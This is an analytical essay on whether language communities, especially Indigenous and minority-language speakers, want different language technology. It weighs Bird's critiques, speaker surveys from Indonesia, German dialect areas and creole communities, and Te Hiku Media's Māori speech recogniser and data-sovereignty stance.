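"Gold data" means clean recordings of one person talking, with every sound transcribed. Speakers may dislike having their hesitations and slips preserved, and would often prefer to leave a polished version. Calling a language "unwritten" describes it by something it lacks, which makes supplying text seem like the obvious remedy.

These phrases show what some researchers assume, but a phrase is not a tool. In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), Bird goes further and lists ten assumptions behind the goal of "language technology for all":

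1. Language technology must be able to simulate human communication.
2. People everywhere should divide speech into separate languages, as Europeans do.
3. Every language should have a standard form.
4. Every language has a standard spelling or would be better off with one.
5. Everybody can read and write their local language, or ought to want to.
6. Everybody speaks one language and uses it for everything.
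7. People keep their languages pure and do not routinely mix them.
8. Communication works like a signal sent down a noisy line and decoded at the other end.
9. Technology can reach many languages only if it is the same for all of them.
10. A system that manipulates enough words and sentences will eventually arrive at their meaning.

Several of these are plainly false as generalisations. Luxembourg alone refutes the sixth. The tenth is a dispute about machines and has little to do with values. A builder could also reject most of the list and still make the same product. To make a text translator, Meta's engineers only have to believe that many people want to write their language, not that everyone does. The list is therefore a stronger objection to the slogan "for all" than to any particular tool.

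Bird gives the example of a woman in Switzerland who wanted to learn about ancestral food from her grandmother in Nigeria. A scholar who knew her suggested a translation app. Bird asked which of more than 20 dialects of Yoruba it would use, and how it would handle ingredients with no English name or remarks that only the family would understand. The woman already mixed some Yoruba into her English and wanted to learn more. Designing an app to translate everything would mean treating the language as an obstacle between her and the recipe, whereas help with a word here and there would let her learn Yoruba as she learned about the food.

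Tests can also reflect a particular view. XQuAD is a reading test that researchers translated from English into other languages, so systems tested in Hindi are scored partly on questions about the Super Bowl. Held and colleagues went through the 47 Wikipedia articles behind the test and found that thirteen were mainly about North America, eleven about Europe and one about Africa.

This makes a modest form of the claim credible. A tool makes some uses of language easier than others, but its users can sometimes change that, as the Lil'wat did when they had letters scraped off a typewriter's type ball. Held and colleagues call such changes appropriation and point to Masakhane, a network where speakers of African languages lead the work of building tools for them. They add that people can appropriate a technology only if they can own, modify and reject it. A commercial model that runs on a company's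 servers is much harder to alter than a typewriter, and the builders' view of language matters most where users cannot change the tool.

### How far communities differ

One community that wants something different is enough to refute the assumption that all communities want the same thing, and Bird gives more than one example. He argues that many Indigenous people value connection and identity above fluency, and cites an Australian survey that supports this. He also estimates that about 6,500 of the world's languages are oral vernaculars, whose speakers use a contact language with outsiders and so have little use for a translator into the vernacular.

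This second point is better evidence that communities have different needs than that they have different values. Two communities may value medical care equally, but only one may need a translator to get it, because the other already speaks the doctor's language. Universal design would still serve the second community badly, but a builder could fix this by learning about its circumstances, without anyone having to settle a disagreement about what is good.

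Bird's alternative is also very general. He writes that people ask an elder instead of looking up information in an oral language, and that such languages have purely local functions. These claims cover thousands of communities, but most of his detailed evidence comes from a few, especially a settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia where he has worked for years.

In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026) suggest testing such claims by asking whether anyone would make them about a widely used language. The paper opens with a parody in which a new benchmark rescues the neglected speakers of English. Few readers would accept a claim about how all speakers of Europe's national languages seek information unless a survey supported it.

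They also examined 100 papers on multilingual technology and less-resourced languages. In 11%, they found unsupported claims that the work would save a language or contribute to decolonisation. They chose some of the papers by searching for words such as "decolonization" and read mainly abstracts and introductions, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole field. They criticise overblown promises about datasets and models, and they cite Bird with approval. Much of what they found supports him. More than half of the papers listed serving communities as a goal, often with little evidence that the work would do so. But they ask for evidence from everyone, and a researcher who speaks for a community in the name of decolonisation needs it as much as one who promises to save its language.

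### Can an optional tool impose anything?

"Outsiders decide" can describe very different acts, including plain imposition. Cooper and colleagues recount that until the middle of the 20th century, the Australian government forced Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people to learn English and forbade them to speak their own languages in government and mission schools.

Some language technology is also applied to people who never agreed to it. Users who object to a platform's automatic filter, for example, can only leave the platform. Held and colleagues describe studies in which automatic filters were more likely to mistake African American English for hate speech, and others in which Black users were more likely to have their posts removed.

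A default is milder than a ban because people can avoid it, though doing so places some burden on them. Suppose a clinic replaces its receptionist with a speech recogniser that understands only the national language. Patients may still speak other languages, but those who do will have to bring a relative or go without an appointment. Whether this counts as imposition depends on how heavy that burden is and whether the clinic offers another way to book.

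The critics' charge of imposition is hardest to defend when a company merely offers a tool. If a community ignores Meta's translator and its life does not change, it is difficult to say what Meta has imposed. The critics answer that a community's life often does change, even when it ignores the tool.

One reason is that money can go to language activities other than the ones a community wants. In a scale that Bird reproduces, Patsy Ngalu Bedford and Siobhan Casson arranged language activities in the Kimberley region of Australia by how far the community directs them. Communities wanted support for activities at one end, while national funding programmes and linguists favoured those at the other. In 2017 an Australian minister brought language workers together to advance "digital solutions" for Indigenous languages. Callum Clayton-Dixon, a young Anaiwan man, told the meeting that people revive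 a language by reconnecting with each other and with their land, not with an app. If a language budget is fixed, each app leaves less money for what he wanted. This argument is good when the app's builder draws on that budget, but it doesn't apply to a company spending money that would never have reached the community.

Another reason is that outsiders can lower a language's prestige without forcing anyone to do anything, and people are more likely to give up a language with low prestige. Bird found that a new standard spelling for Kunwinjku, the language of the region where he works, made people afraid to write because they now knew there was a correct spelling they had not learned. But he also notes that a dictionary app can raise a language's prestige, so an optional tool could have either effect.

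Quijano's account of seduction takes the point about prestige further. If people choose the dominant culture's tools because that culture controls jobs and schooling, their choice may be weak evidence of what they value. This is plausible, but critics can easily make it impossible to disprove by treating refusal of a tool as evidence of a community's own values and acceptance as evidence of seduction. A fairer test is whether people would still choose the tool if refusing it did not harm their work, schooling or standing. The Lil'wat typewriter seems to pass, since people went to some trouble to adapt it.

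The critics' strongest answer is that a builder needs recordings or text before there is anything to offer, so the project can affect people who will never use the result. Bird predicts that large technology companies will tell small communities to supply more data if they want better tools. *Plurification in/of language technology* (2026) similarly objects that many projects treat communities as sources of data and keep decisions, infrastructure and long-term benefits under central control. Being free to decline a finished product does not help someone whose recordings a company used without permission. This objection is sound, but it is about how builders work. A builder could meet it by asking permission and sharing control of the data, and still make the same tool for everybody.

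These answers show that an optional tool can impose something on a community when it uses up the community's money, lowers the standing of its speech or depends on data taken without consent. They do not show that every optional tool does so.

### When a mistake becomes a wrong

Critics think that colonial history makes it more than an ordinary design mistake when an outsider misjudges what speakers of Indigenous languages need. Governments attacked these languages because they sustained people's identity and their ties to the land. Australia had more than 250 local languages before colonisation, and Cooper and colleagues report that people now use or are reviving just over 120. In the critics' view, an outsider who decides what the speakers of those languages need is repeating, on a small scale, what governments did to their grandparents.

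This history explains why the same act can hurt one community more than another, but it is less convincing as the whole reason why the act is wrong. A technology company is not the government that ran the mission schools, and some companies come from countries that were colonies themselves. It would still be wrong for such a company to ignore the refusal of a people who had never been colonised, so history cannot be the only reason.

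Bird and Schwartz both point to a better basis in the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to self-determination and to control over cultural heritage. On this view, overriding a people's decision about its language is wrong no matter who does it, and a history of suppression makes it worse. But the right belongs to peoples, and not every language community is a people. Portuguese speakers, for example, have no common body that could accept or refuse a tool for all of them.

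Colonial history can also be a reason to build language technology. A government that spent decades driving a language out of its schools may owe the speakers some repair, and they may want part of it as technology. Bird himself says it would be counterproductive for technologists to lose interest in Indigenous languages.

### Disagreement and universal standards

Even if communities hold different values about language, a single standard could still apply to all of them. People once disagreed about whether slavery was wrong, and slaveholders' belief that it was right did not make it right for them. People can disagree because a question has no common answer, but also because some of them are mistaken or have something to gain.

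The origin of a standard also doesn't settle whether it is good. Quijano and Grosfoguel give reasons to be suspicious when powerful people call their own ideas universal, but that suspicion is a reason to check the ideas with others, who may accept them. Even if the rule that a translator must not change the dose of a medicine came from a European laboratory, a Warlpiri speaker would have as much reason to insist on it as a German speaker.

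The critics also need universal standards. Schwartz wants researchers to do no harm to any Indigenous community, and Quijano calls for the freedom of all peoples to choose between cultural orientations. If these principles applied only to people who already accepted them, a builder who rejected them would do nothing wrong by ignoring a community's refusal. Castro-Gómez (2019), from whom Grosfoguel took the idea of the zero-point, makes a similar argument from inside the movement. In *¿Qué hacer con los universalismos occidentales?*, he objects to the habit of linking every universal claim to colonial ideology, and thinks that decolonisation would lose its political relevance if it gave up such claims.

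The founding texts are more open to universal standards than the slogans suggest. Quijano hoped that exchange between cultures, once free of domination, would be the basis of "another rationality" that could legitimately claim some universality. In Eurozine's *Transmodernity, border thinking, and global coloniality*, Grosfoguel asks how to overcome a Eurocentric modernity without throwing away the best of it. Both object to a standard that one side wrote alone and declared valid for everybody, but they can still accept that people could arrive at a common standard together.

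Bird's most sweeping restatement also depends on a universal value. In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, Bird (2025) argues that large-scale AI is speeding up converging crises of ecology, meaning and language. He accuses language engineers of clinging to a story about scale and treating their work as value-free, and he wants a field centred on "human flourishing on a living planet". He had made the charge about value-free engineering before, but the ecological charge is new to the argument and can conflict with self-determination. If a community asked for a chatbot built on a large commercial model, respect for its decision would be a reason to provide one, but the damage Bird attributes to such models would be a reason to refuse.

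## Do language communities want different technology?

The critics claim that communities want different tools, and researchers can test this by asking them. Since 2016, several teams have asked speakers in Indonesia, Europe and the Americas, as well as speakers of creoles, languages that grew out of contact between several others, often under slavery or colonial rule. In most places, speakers wanted both tools that understand speech and help with finding information. They disagreed much more about spelling and about machines that write or speak the local language.

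### Who answered the surveys

The survey that covers the most languages comes from Indonesia, where people speak more than 700 regional languages besides Indonesian, the national language. For *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025) collected 811 valid responses from speakers of 70 of these languages. In late 2024 they sent an online form to teachers, universities, journalists and local language groups, and offered a prize draw. They discarded responses from anyone who failed a simple check, such as adding 100 and 100.

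Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and Low German, a regional language of northern Germany and the Netherlands. Soria, Quochi and Russo, in *The DLDP Survey on Digital Use and Usability*, analysed 1,301 replies they collected in 2016 from speakers of Basque, Breton, Karelian and Sardinian.

Two smaller studies relied more on conversation and written comments. Lent, Ogueji and colleagues (2022), in *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs*, talked to experts and surveyed 37 creole speakers they found on Twitter and Reddit. Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, questioned 22 Indigenous activists, teachers and community leaders in the Americas, from peoples such as the Quechua, Maya and Zapotec.

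None of these samples is random. All five teams recruited mainly online, so they reached people who already use phones or computers. More than four-fifths of the Indonesian respondents had been to university. Lent and colleagues could not reach creole speakers who know neither English nor French, and who may need the tools most. *Kreyòl-MT* (2024), a project that builds machine translation for creoles, predicts that people who speak only a creole will benefit most. It adds that many of them have limited literacy and might get more from speech translation than from text.

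People who campaign for a language are also more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. In the German survey, 35% of respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Soria and colleagues warn that activists use their language more assertively than average speakers do, yet they found most of their respondents with the help of language associations. One partner in their project was the European Language Equality Network (ELEN), which campaigns for minority languages. In *Urgent need for digital development of lesser used languages* (2017), ELEN interpreted the survey as showing that speakers want to "live every aspect of their lives in their language". Only 43% of the German respondents, activists included, wanted to use their dialect in all areas of life.

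### What the Indonesian scores mean

Al Kautsar and colleagues asked about six tools and turned the answers into an importance score. "Very important" earns 3 points, "important" 2, "not very important" 1 and "not important" 0. The score is the total number of points divided by the highest total possible:

$$\text{Importance score} = \frac{3N_{\text{very important}} + 2N_{\text{important}} + N_{\text{not very important}}}{3N}$$

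*N* is the number of respondents, and each *N* with a label is the number who gave that answer. If everybody chose "important", the score would be 0.667.

| Tool for regional languages | All (811) | Threatened languages (196) | "Moribund" languages (17) | Have used such a tool | Have not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.576 |
| Machine translation | 0.771 | 0.804 | 0.608 | 0.775 | 0.713 |
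| Grammar checker | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.451 | 0.724 | 0.606 |
| Speech synthesis | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.510 | 0.733 | 0.551 |
| Speech recognition | 0.678 | 0.731 | 0.490 | 0.714 | 0.560 |
| Digital assistant | 0.664 | 0.723 | 0.569 | 0.705 | 0.509 |

Even the lowest overall score, 0.664 for digital assistants such as Siri, means that the average respondent considered the tool important. The scores of the bottom four tools are so close that their order means little.

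The lead of search engines and translation is less certain than it looks, because the questions about them were different. Respondents rated how important most tools were "for your needs", but how important search engines were "for regional languages", and a person could think such a search engine good for the language without intending to use it. For translation, respondents ticked the directions that mattered to them, and anyone who ticked at least one was counted as finding translation "important" or "very important". Since only 6% ticked "not important", translation could not have scored below about 0.63.

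Speakers of threatened languages rated all six tools above the average. The researchers used "threatened" loosely, including languages that all generations still speak and whose position is listed as sustainable in Ethnologue, the catalogue they relied on.

The 17 speakers of "moribund" languages, which parents no longer pass on to their children, rated search engines about as highly as everyone else did but rated the other five tools much lower. This is very weak evidence about dying languages, because 12 of the 17 speak Hakka, a Chinese language with tens of millions of speakers outside Indonesia.

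Al Kautsar and colleagues suspect that these speakers no longer find their language practical. A government official they interviewed gave the example of Beilel, a language that only five pairs of siblings still know, and barely. The community declined the government's offers to help revive it. The researchers conclude that developers should act before other languages reach this stage. That may be good advice for languages whose speakers want help, but earlier tools might not have changed the Beilel community's mind.

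### Information, translation and speech

Respondents in most of the surveys wanted access to information. In Indonesia, 70% of respondents would use an assistant in their regional language to look things up, and 60% would use it for learning. When Mager and colleagues asked which subjects a translator should cover, 14 of the 22 participants favoured medicine and health, and 14 favoured science and education. Speakers of several creoles wanted better online search in their own language, and translation that would give them access to other parts of the world.

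German dialect speakers were less keen. They split evenly on search engines that accept dialect, with 43% for and 43% against. Some said they found it easier to write in Standard German, while others wanted to search for dialect words that have no standard equivalent.

Al Kautsar and colleagues attribute the high Indonesian scores to language barriers, and their data suggest that these barriers are mostly between regions. About 88% of respondents said they often met people whose regional language they could not understand. Being able to search in the national language does not explain the difference between Germans and Indonesians, because the Indonesian respondents answered a questionnaire in Indonesian and so could search in it too.

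Their choices of translation direction fit this explanation. About 72% wanted translation from regional languages into Indonesian, 53% wanted the reverse, and 48% wanted translation between regional languages. Fewer than 4% wanted translation from foreign languages into regional ones. In the German survey, too, translation from the dialect into Standard German had the most support of the four directions, and translation from foreign languages into the dialect had the lowest average rating.

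These answers support Bird's view that people who speak a contact language have little use for a translator into their vernacular. Meta's translator can turn English into a local language, the direction of translation that Indonesian and German respondents valued least. However, people who speak only a local language would need translation in that direction, and an online form in the national language would not reach them.

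Speech tools are the other common wish. They were the most popular technology among creole speakers, many of whom rarely write their language. In the German survey, 71% wanted digital assistants that understand dialect, while 20% did not, and 61% wanted software that turns spoken dialect into written Standard German. Speech recognition came lower in the Indonesian ranking, but 74% still considered it important or very important.

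A project in South Tyrol, a mainly German-speaking province of Italy, shows that some of this demand is more than a formality. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) describes how a request from within the community led researchers to adapt OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, to the local dialects. The adapted model transcribes dialect speech into Standard German with a word error rate of 12%, down from 56%, and a heritage project is using it to transcribe archive recordings.

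### Spelling and output in the local language

Spellcheckers are among the most ordinary language technologies, yet they divide speakers more than any other. In the German survey, 59% of respondents opposed a spellchecker for their dialect and 65% opposed a standard spelling. Several said they wanted their writing to show exactly how they speak and would be annoyed by a program that "corrected" it to an arbitrary standard.

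Lent and colleagues found a similar division between speakers of two creoles. Haitian Creole speakers mostly welcomed spellcheckers, but Nigerian Pidgin speakers would avoid them because they restrict how people write. Haiti has had an academy for its creole since 2014, while many Nigerians value the variety in Pidgin. The survey had 37 respondents in all, and the paper does not give the number for each creole, so the contrast may depend on a few people.

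The German survey has larger groups to compare. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (against) to 5 (in favour).

| Proposal | Low German (58) | Other dialects in Germany and Austria (191) | Swiss German (46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard spelling | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Spellchecker | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Assistant that understands dialect | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Assistant that answers in dialect | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
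| Dialect speech into Standard German text | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Dialect speech into dialect text | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Translation from Standard German into dialect | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Of 13 tools, respondents overall rated assistants that understand dialect highest and spellcheckers lowest. Following this ranking would suit the Swiss respondents, but Low German speakers rated spellcheckers slightly above such assistants.

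A rough calculation suggests that activism does not explain most of the Low German respondents' higher ratings for spellcheckers. About 70% of them were activists, compared with 30% of the other speakers in Germany and Austria. Activists in the whole survey rated spellcheckers 0.8 higher than other people did, so an extra 40 percentage points of activists would raise the average by about 0.3, but the Low German average is 1.6 higher. As a possible explanation, Blaschke and colleagues note that Low German already has several proposed spelling systems, whereas the Swiss typically speak dialect and write Standard German.

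Respondents also preferred machines that understand their dialect to machines that produce it. Assistants that only need to understand dialect had 71% support, compared with 48% for assistants that answer in it. For chatbots, the figures were 52% and 34%. Respondents worried that a machine would get their dialect wrong.

Louisiana Creole, an endangered language, is an exception to this preference. Lent and colleagues report interest in translating English and French material into it, so that people could enjoy new subjects in the language while relearning it. Low German is also losing speakers, and its respondents were keener than other respondents on translation into their language. People who speak a language every day may mostly want technology that can process it, while people who are trying to revive one want more to read and hear. This is only a guess from a few groups, and it does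 not explain why the Swiss, who nearly all speak dialect daily, also wanted transcripts in dialect.

Some speakers saw little need for any tools. Speakers and experts struggled to think of a use for technology in Hawaiian Pidgin, because nearly everyone who speaks it is also highly proficient in English. When asked whether people wanted language technology, one respondent in the creole study replied, "Why would you waste time doing that?!"

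Lent and colleagues attribute such differences to three factors: whether a community uses several languages, how well its members speak the more prestigious one, and how far society accepts the creole. The first two are circumstances, not values. The dispute over spelling is better evidence that communities differ in their values, because it persists among people who could all use the tool. Speakers disagree about whether having one correct form helps or harms a language.

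### How experience affects what people say they want

Only 14% of the German respondents knew of any technology for their dialect. The others had to imagine the tools they were judging, based on what they knew of tools in Standard German or English and how well they expected a dialect version to work.

In Indonesia, people who had used a type of tool in any language wanted it in their regional language more than people who had not. Digital assistants scored 0.705 among people who had used one and 0.509 among people who had not. This gap of 0.196 is as large as the gap between the most and least wanted tools in the whole survey. The low rank of assistants may therefore be partly due to the 169 respondents who had never tried one. The gap is wider for search engines, but only 11 people had never used one.

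The figures do not prove that experience creates demand, because people who expect to like a tool are more likely to try it. Some groups also do not fit the pattern. Respondents in eastern Indonesia were less familiar with the tools than those in the west, yet they rated digital assistants higher, at 0.737 against 0.634. People who had never used a translator also rated translation highly, at 0.713.

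Existing tools also affect which language people use, even when they say they want to use their own. A third of the Basque respondents found Spanish tools easier, partly because software in Basque was harder to find and install. Many Sardinian speakers preferred the Italian Wikipedia because it contained more information, and almost half did not know that a Sardinian one existed. These people might choose differently if Basque software were easy to install and Sardinian articles were as detailed as the Italian ones.

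Speakers of very large languages differ in the same way. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots whether they are machines, also asked participants which language they use with AI. Most of those whose main language was Hindi said they used English, while Spanish speakers used Spanish. The answers do not show whether the Hindi speakers preferred English or had found that chatbots worked better in it. Platzgummer and colleagues expect South Tyroleans to keep using Standard German with such tools because they speak it well and associate technology with standard languages.

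People can also approve of a tool they would not use. Blaschke and colleagues asked whether certain tools should exist. They considered asking whether people would use them, but left this out to keep the questionnaire short. The answers to two other questions suggest that the difference matters. While 54% thought more technology would make their dialect more attractive to young people, only 31% said they would speak or write it more often themselves.

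People who have never had a good tool in their language may give a low score because they have stopped wishing for one, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a community would not want a tool that worked well, and a high score is weak evidence that it would use one.

### Different tools, or the same tools on different terms?

The 22 Indigenous participants in the Americas provide the clearest evidence that people may want an ordinary tool on their own terms. A strong majority thought that machine translation would benefit their language. They suggested using it in hospitals, government offices and schools, and some expected it to raise the language's status. Seventeen of the 22 (77.3%) reported that their community had no restrictions on sharing the language with outsiders. One wrote that "No one has the right to restrict the spread of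 the language".

The researchers found this enthusiasm surprising, but many participants attached conditions to it. They feared bad translations of cultural terms, and one warned that experts might try to standardise a language with many variants. Some wanted to keep ceremonies and sacred songs out of any system. Others worried that outsiders could follow community meetings, which are now private because outsiders don't understand the language. The group split almost evenly, apparently 12 to 10, over whether to release an experimental translator that still made mistakes.

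Participants named religion more often than any other danger. Missionaries had used Bible translations to change Indigenous cultures, and Mager and colleagues advise researchers who have no close relationship with a community to avoid using the Bible. For most languages, though, the Bible was the only text Meta could use to test its translator. A speaker could therefore want the translator but object to Meta testing it on the Bible.

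The participants wanted speakers to take part in the research, and most thought the data should be public, but they disagreed about who should own it. Of their answers about ownership, 29.4% were for the community, 20.6% for the speakers who took part, and about 17% for the outside researchers. One participant distrusted universities because they held recordings that the participant's own people could not hear.

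Indonesians seem more relaxed, since 89% said they would not mind researchers using public social media posts in their language. But respondents were first told that the technology needed such data, and the only "not bothered" option included the reason "because the data is publicly available". The questionnaire had no questions about recordings of elders or private messages. The two surveys are therefore poor evidence that Indonesians and Indigenous Americans disagree about data.

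Speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin saw little use for tools in their creole, but they complained that English navigation systems failed to recognize their accents and could not pronounce local street names. Lent and colleagues report that creole speakers may prefer a fix for such problems to a separate system for the creole. Such a fix would give them the same product as everyone else, with changes that only local people would know to ask for.

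The evidence mostly suggests that communities want similar things from search, speech recognition and translation, but on their own terms. Those terms can include which direction a tool translates in, which topics it leaves out and who works on it. There is stronger evidence that communities differ over spellcheckers and output in the local language, because some groups ask for these and others reject them. A developer could reasonably start work on recognising a community's speech before knowing much about its preferences, provided that people agreed to supply the recordings, but it would be a mistake to build a spellchecker without first finding out whether the community wants one.

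The surveys are a much weaker test of the more radical claim that communities want something quite different from what engineers make. In the Indonesian and German surveys, researchers chose a list of familiar products and asked people to rate them. The list had no option for someone who wanted to search recordings of elders. In a workshop where they could design their own tools, the teachers in Hawai'i thought of tracing a source's genealogy. A list of six products would probably not have prompted that idea.

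Ratings also don't require respondents to set priorities. An Indonesian respondent could call all six tools "very important", but a community with a small language budget has to choose what to fund, so Callum Clayton-Dixon's objection to apps matters here. None of the five studies reports asking people to make such a choice. Researchers could test his view by asking respondents to divide an imaginary sum between, for example, a translator, a teacher's salary and a month on the land with elders.

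## Is the objection to the technology or to who controls it?

A community that turns down a speech recogniser may have no use for one, or it may want one and object to an outside company owning it. The company can meet the second objection by handing over control, but that would not help a community that doesn't need the recogniser. Two projects, one in northern Australia and one in Aotearoa New Zealand, help to distinguish these objections.

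### Guided tours in Kabulwarnamyo

In 2017, Bird began working in Kabulwarnamyo, a small Aboriginal settlement that people can reach only by light plane for five months of the year. He had spent thirty years on technology for endangered languages, and he set out to make resources for Kunwinjku, a language with about 2,000 speakers.

The residents were not keen on the work he had in mind. When he asked Kamarrang Stuart Guymala, a ranger who became his main teacher, to come and do "language work", the other rangers burst out laughing. The word he had used for "work" meant ceremonial or physical labour, and they thought of sitting over notebooks and tea as time off. Some people stayed away from his activities.

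Then Bird noticed that residents already showed visitors around, to keep them safe and to stop them disturbing a sacred site. He asked Kamarrang for a tour. Kamarrang objected that Bird already knew the place, so Bird suggested they pretend he didn't, and switched on a recorder. For later tours, a senior elder approved a route with 18 stops, including a spring, a pandanus grove, the helipad and the founder's grave. Eight people each recorded a tour along it. At each stop Bird asked what something was, and the guides decided what to teach him. The recordings total about 1 hour and 41 minutes.

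Afterwards Bird and Kamarrang went through the recordings phrase by phrase. Bird repeated what he had heard, and Kamarrang corrected him until he could say it without a mistake, which brought out syllables that people swallow in fast speech. Bird also transcribed everything, but a newcomer does not need the transcript. She stands in the pandanus grove and listens to a recording of someone explaining the trees in front of her, in Kunwinjku with the odd English word such as "basket". The recording would make little sense away from the grove. If she still does not understand, she has to ask a resident, which is why Bird left the collection incomplete.

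This time people took part gladly. One man asked to redo his tour, and others who had watched their neighbours wanted to give their own version. The pay may have helped, since every guide earned the standard rate for cultural work. The guides also liked seeing a westerner respect their knowledge, and many were glad not to have to write. Showing visitors around already carried prestige because the visitors include government officials and diplomats. Kamarrang asked for a recording of the tour in Australian English so that he could give it that way himself.

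Bird kept the collection private because he saw no other way to be sure how people would use it. By his account, the residents had resisted work that sought to "capture, commodify, and carry off their language". They objected to the purpose of the work as well as to who controlled it, but not to recorders or phones. But his evidence is about collecting data. He does not report offering anyone a working Kunwinjku speech recogniser, so it is hard to know whether the people who avoided his earlier tasks would have wanted one.

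He calls his approach relational NLP. In his history of the field, programmers first wrote rules of grammar and treated language as a code. Since the 1990s they have trained systems on large collections of text and speech, and treated language as data. Relational NLP would treat language as something people do together in a particular place. A good tool would then send people to each other and leave them more capable without it. For example, an app might detect where a learner is standing, estimate from her recent speech how much Kunwinjku she knows, and suggest words that suit that place.

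The app is only an idea, and Bird did not measure whether the tours helped newcomers to learn. The app would need to recognise at least some Kunwinjku speech. Relational NLP may therefore change how developers use speech recognition more than it reduces the need for it.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted speech recognition from the start. The broadcaster is a charity that belongs jointly to five iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ, the country's public radio network. Since the 1990s, its staff have been recording elders who grew up speaking Māori, and they needed transcripts so that people could find material in the archive.

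The broadcaster would have had to build the tool itself even if it had not cared who owned it. Keoni Mahelona, its chief technology officer, explains in the slides for *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022) that the big technology companies did not yet see an economic opportunity in Māori.

Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, describe how Te Hiku built its speech recogniser. A community campaign gathered nearly 400 hours of speech with matching text, and the team used it to train a first model with software from Mozilla. They later trained another model from scratch on both Māori and New Zealand English, because speakers switch between the two. This later model uses a design from the chip company Nvidia and has 120 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the large versions of OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper, have 1,550 million.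 Te Hiku's word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong, has dropped from 27% to 10% since the first version. *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), an article on Telkom University's website, gives Te Hiku's accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech.

Te Hiku built its speech recognizer, a standard tool, with other people's software, but rejected the standard test, FLEURS, which is widely used to test speech recognition in many languages. Te Hiku's language experts marked the test's Māori sentences as they would mark a student's work. The sentences are translated from Wikipedia and mention Māori people only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago. The translator rendered the "heavy" in "heavy traffic" as *taumaha*, which describes physical or emotional weight. Two of the four speakers pronounced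 Māori poorly.

Te Hiku therefore made its own test, Te Taumata, with 37 speakers. The team cares most about the part with four speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori in homes with little English, because the community wants learners to recover the way these speakers sound. As the recogniser got better at transcribing these four, it got worse on FLEURS, so a leaderboard based on FLEURS would have shown a decline.

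The choice made results slightly worse for younger speakers who had learned Māori as children and for bilingual speech, although Duncan and colleagues expect younger speakers and adult learners to be the most likely users. They call the loss acceptable because the community prioritises the older sound. Te Hiku also withholds the test, Te Taumata, from the public to protect the community's sovereignty. It works with others who develop Māori speech recognition, but outsiders cannot simply download the test to check the 10% figure.

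### Whisper and data sovereignty

Once Te Hiku had good recordings, companies wanted them. Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai (2024), in *Language Technologies as if People Mattered*, report that Te Hiku refused to sell or license the recordings to non-Māori developers. An employee recalled that their grandparents had the language beaten out of them, and said of the companies, "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

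Te Hiku Media shares its tools under the Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) Licence. In the licence, it argues that open access mainly helps those with the resources to exploit it, and that Māori would let others colonise them digitally if they simply opened up their tools and data. Anyone who submits recordings for processing keeps guardianship of them. Te Hiku Media also forbids people to use Kaituhi, one of its tools, to build Māori datasets or language models. The licence is a state innovation lab's default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

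A licence binds the people who use Te Hiku's tools, but it cannot stop a company from collecting Māori speech elsewhere. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, which it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* (2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, more than three times what Te Hiku had gathered for its first model.

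Members of Te Hiku's team responded with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They acknowledge that a single model that can transcribe many languages is "ground-breaking". They mainly ask where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build a model from the data and release it openly (quoted in Willison, 2023). Markl and colleagues think it unlikely that OpenAI used Te Hiku's own recordings. The complaint is that OpenAI trained on Māori speech without meaningful consent from Māori.

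Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that generative AI can help to revive Indigenous languages but that "it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori". He could therefore object to Whisper even if he thought it an excellent product. OpenAI gave Whisper away, so it was not selling the language back to anyone. A Māori speaker who wants captions for a video may be glad of it, and whoever put the recordings online had already made them public. These points are a fair defence against the charge that Whisper harms individual speakers, but they do not answer Jones's objection.

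His position has not changed. "Each community must maintain control of its data," he says in Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025). Other Māori projects take a similar position. The article on Telkom University's website describes a synthetic voice, modelled on a speaker from the Waikato region, that the researcher Te Taka Keegan has not released. He thinks the speaker's three tribes should be its guardians, rather than his university, and is discussing this with them.

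Some Māori institutions do work with large companies. Tukaki (2026), in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*, reports that Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the state's Māori language commission, has collaborated with Google on the pronunciation of place names. The commission evidently thought that correct pronunciation was worth working on even though Google still owns the maps.

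Indigenous researchers have turned demands like Te Hiku's into general rules. The best known are the CARE principles of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network. The name stands for four requirements:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of data about them.
- Authority to control: they have the right to govern that data, including who may use it.
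- Responsibility: people who work with the data must show how they are supporting self-determination and collective benefit.
- Ethics: the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples come first at every stage, from collection to later reuse.

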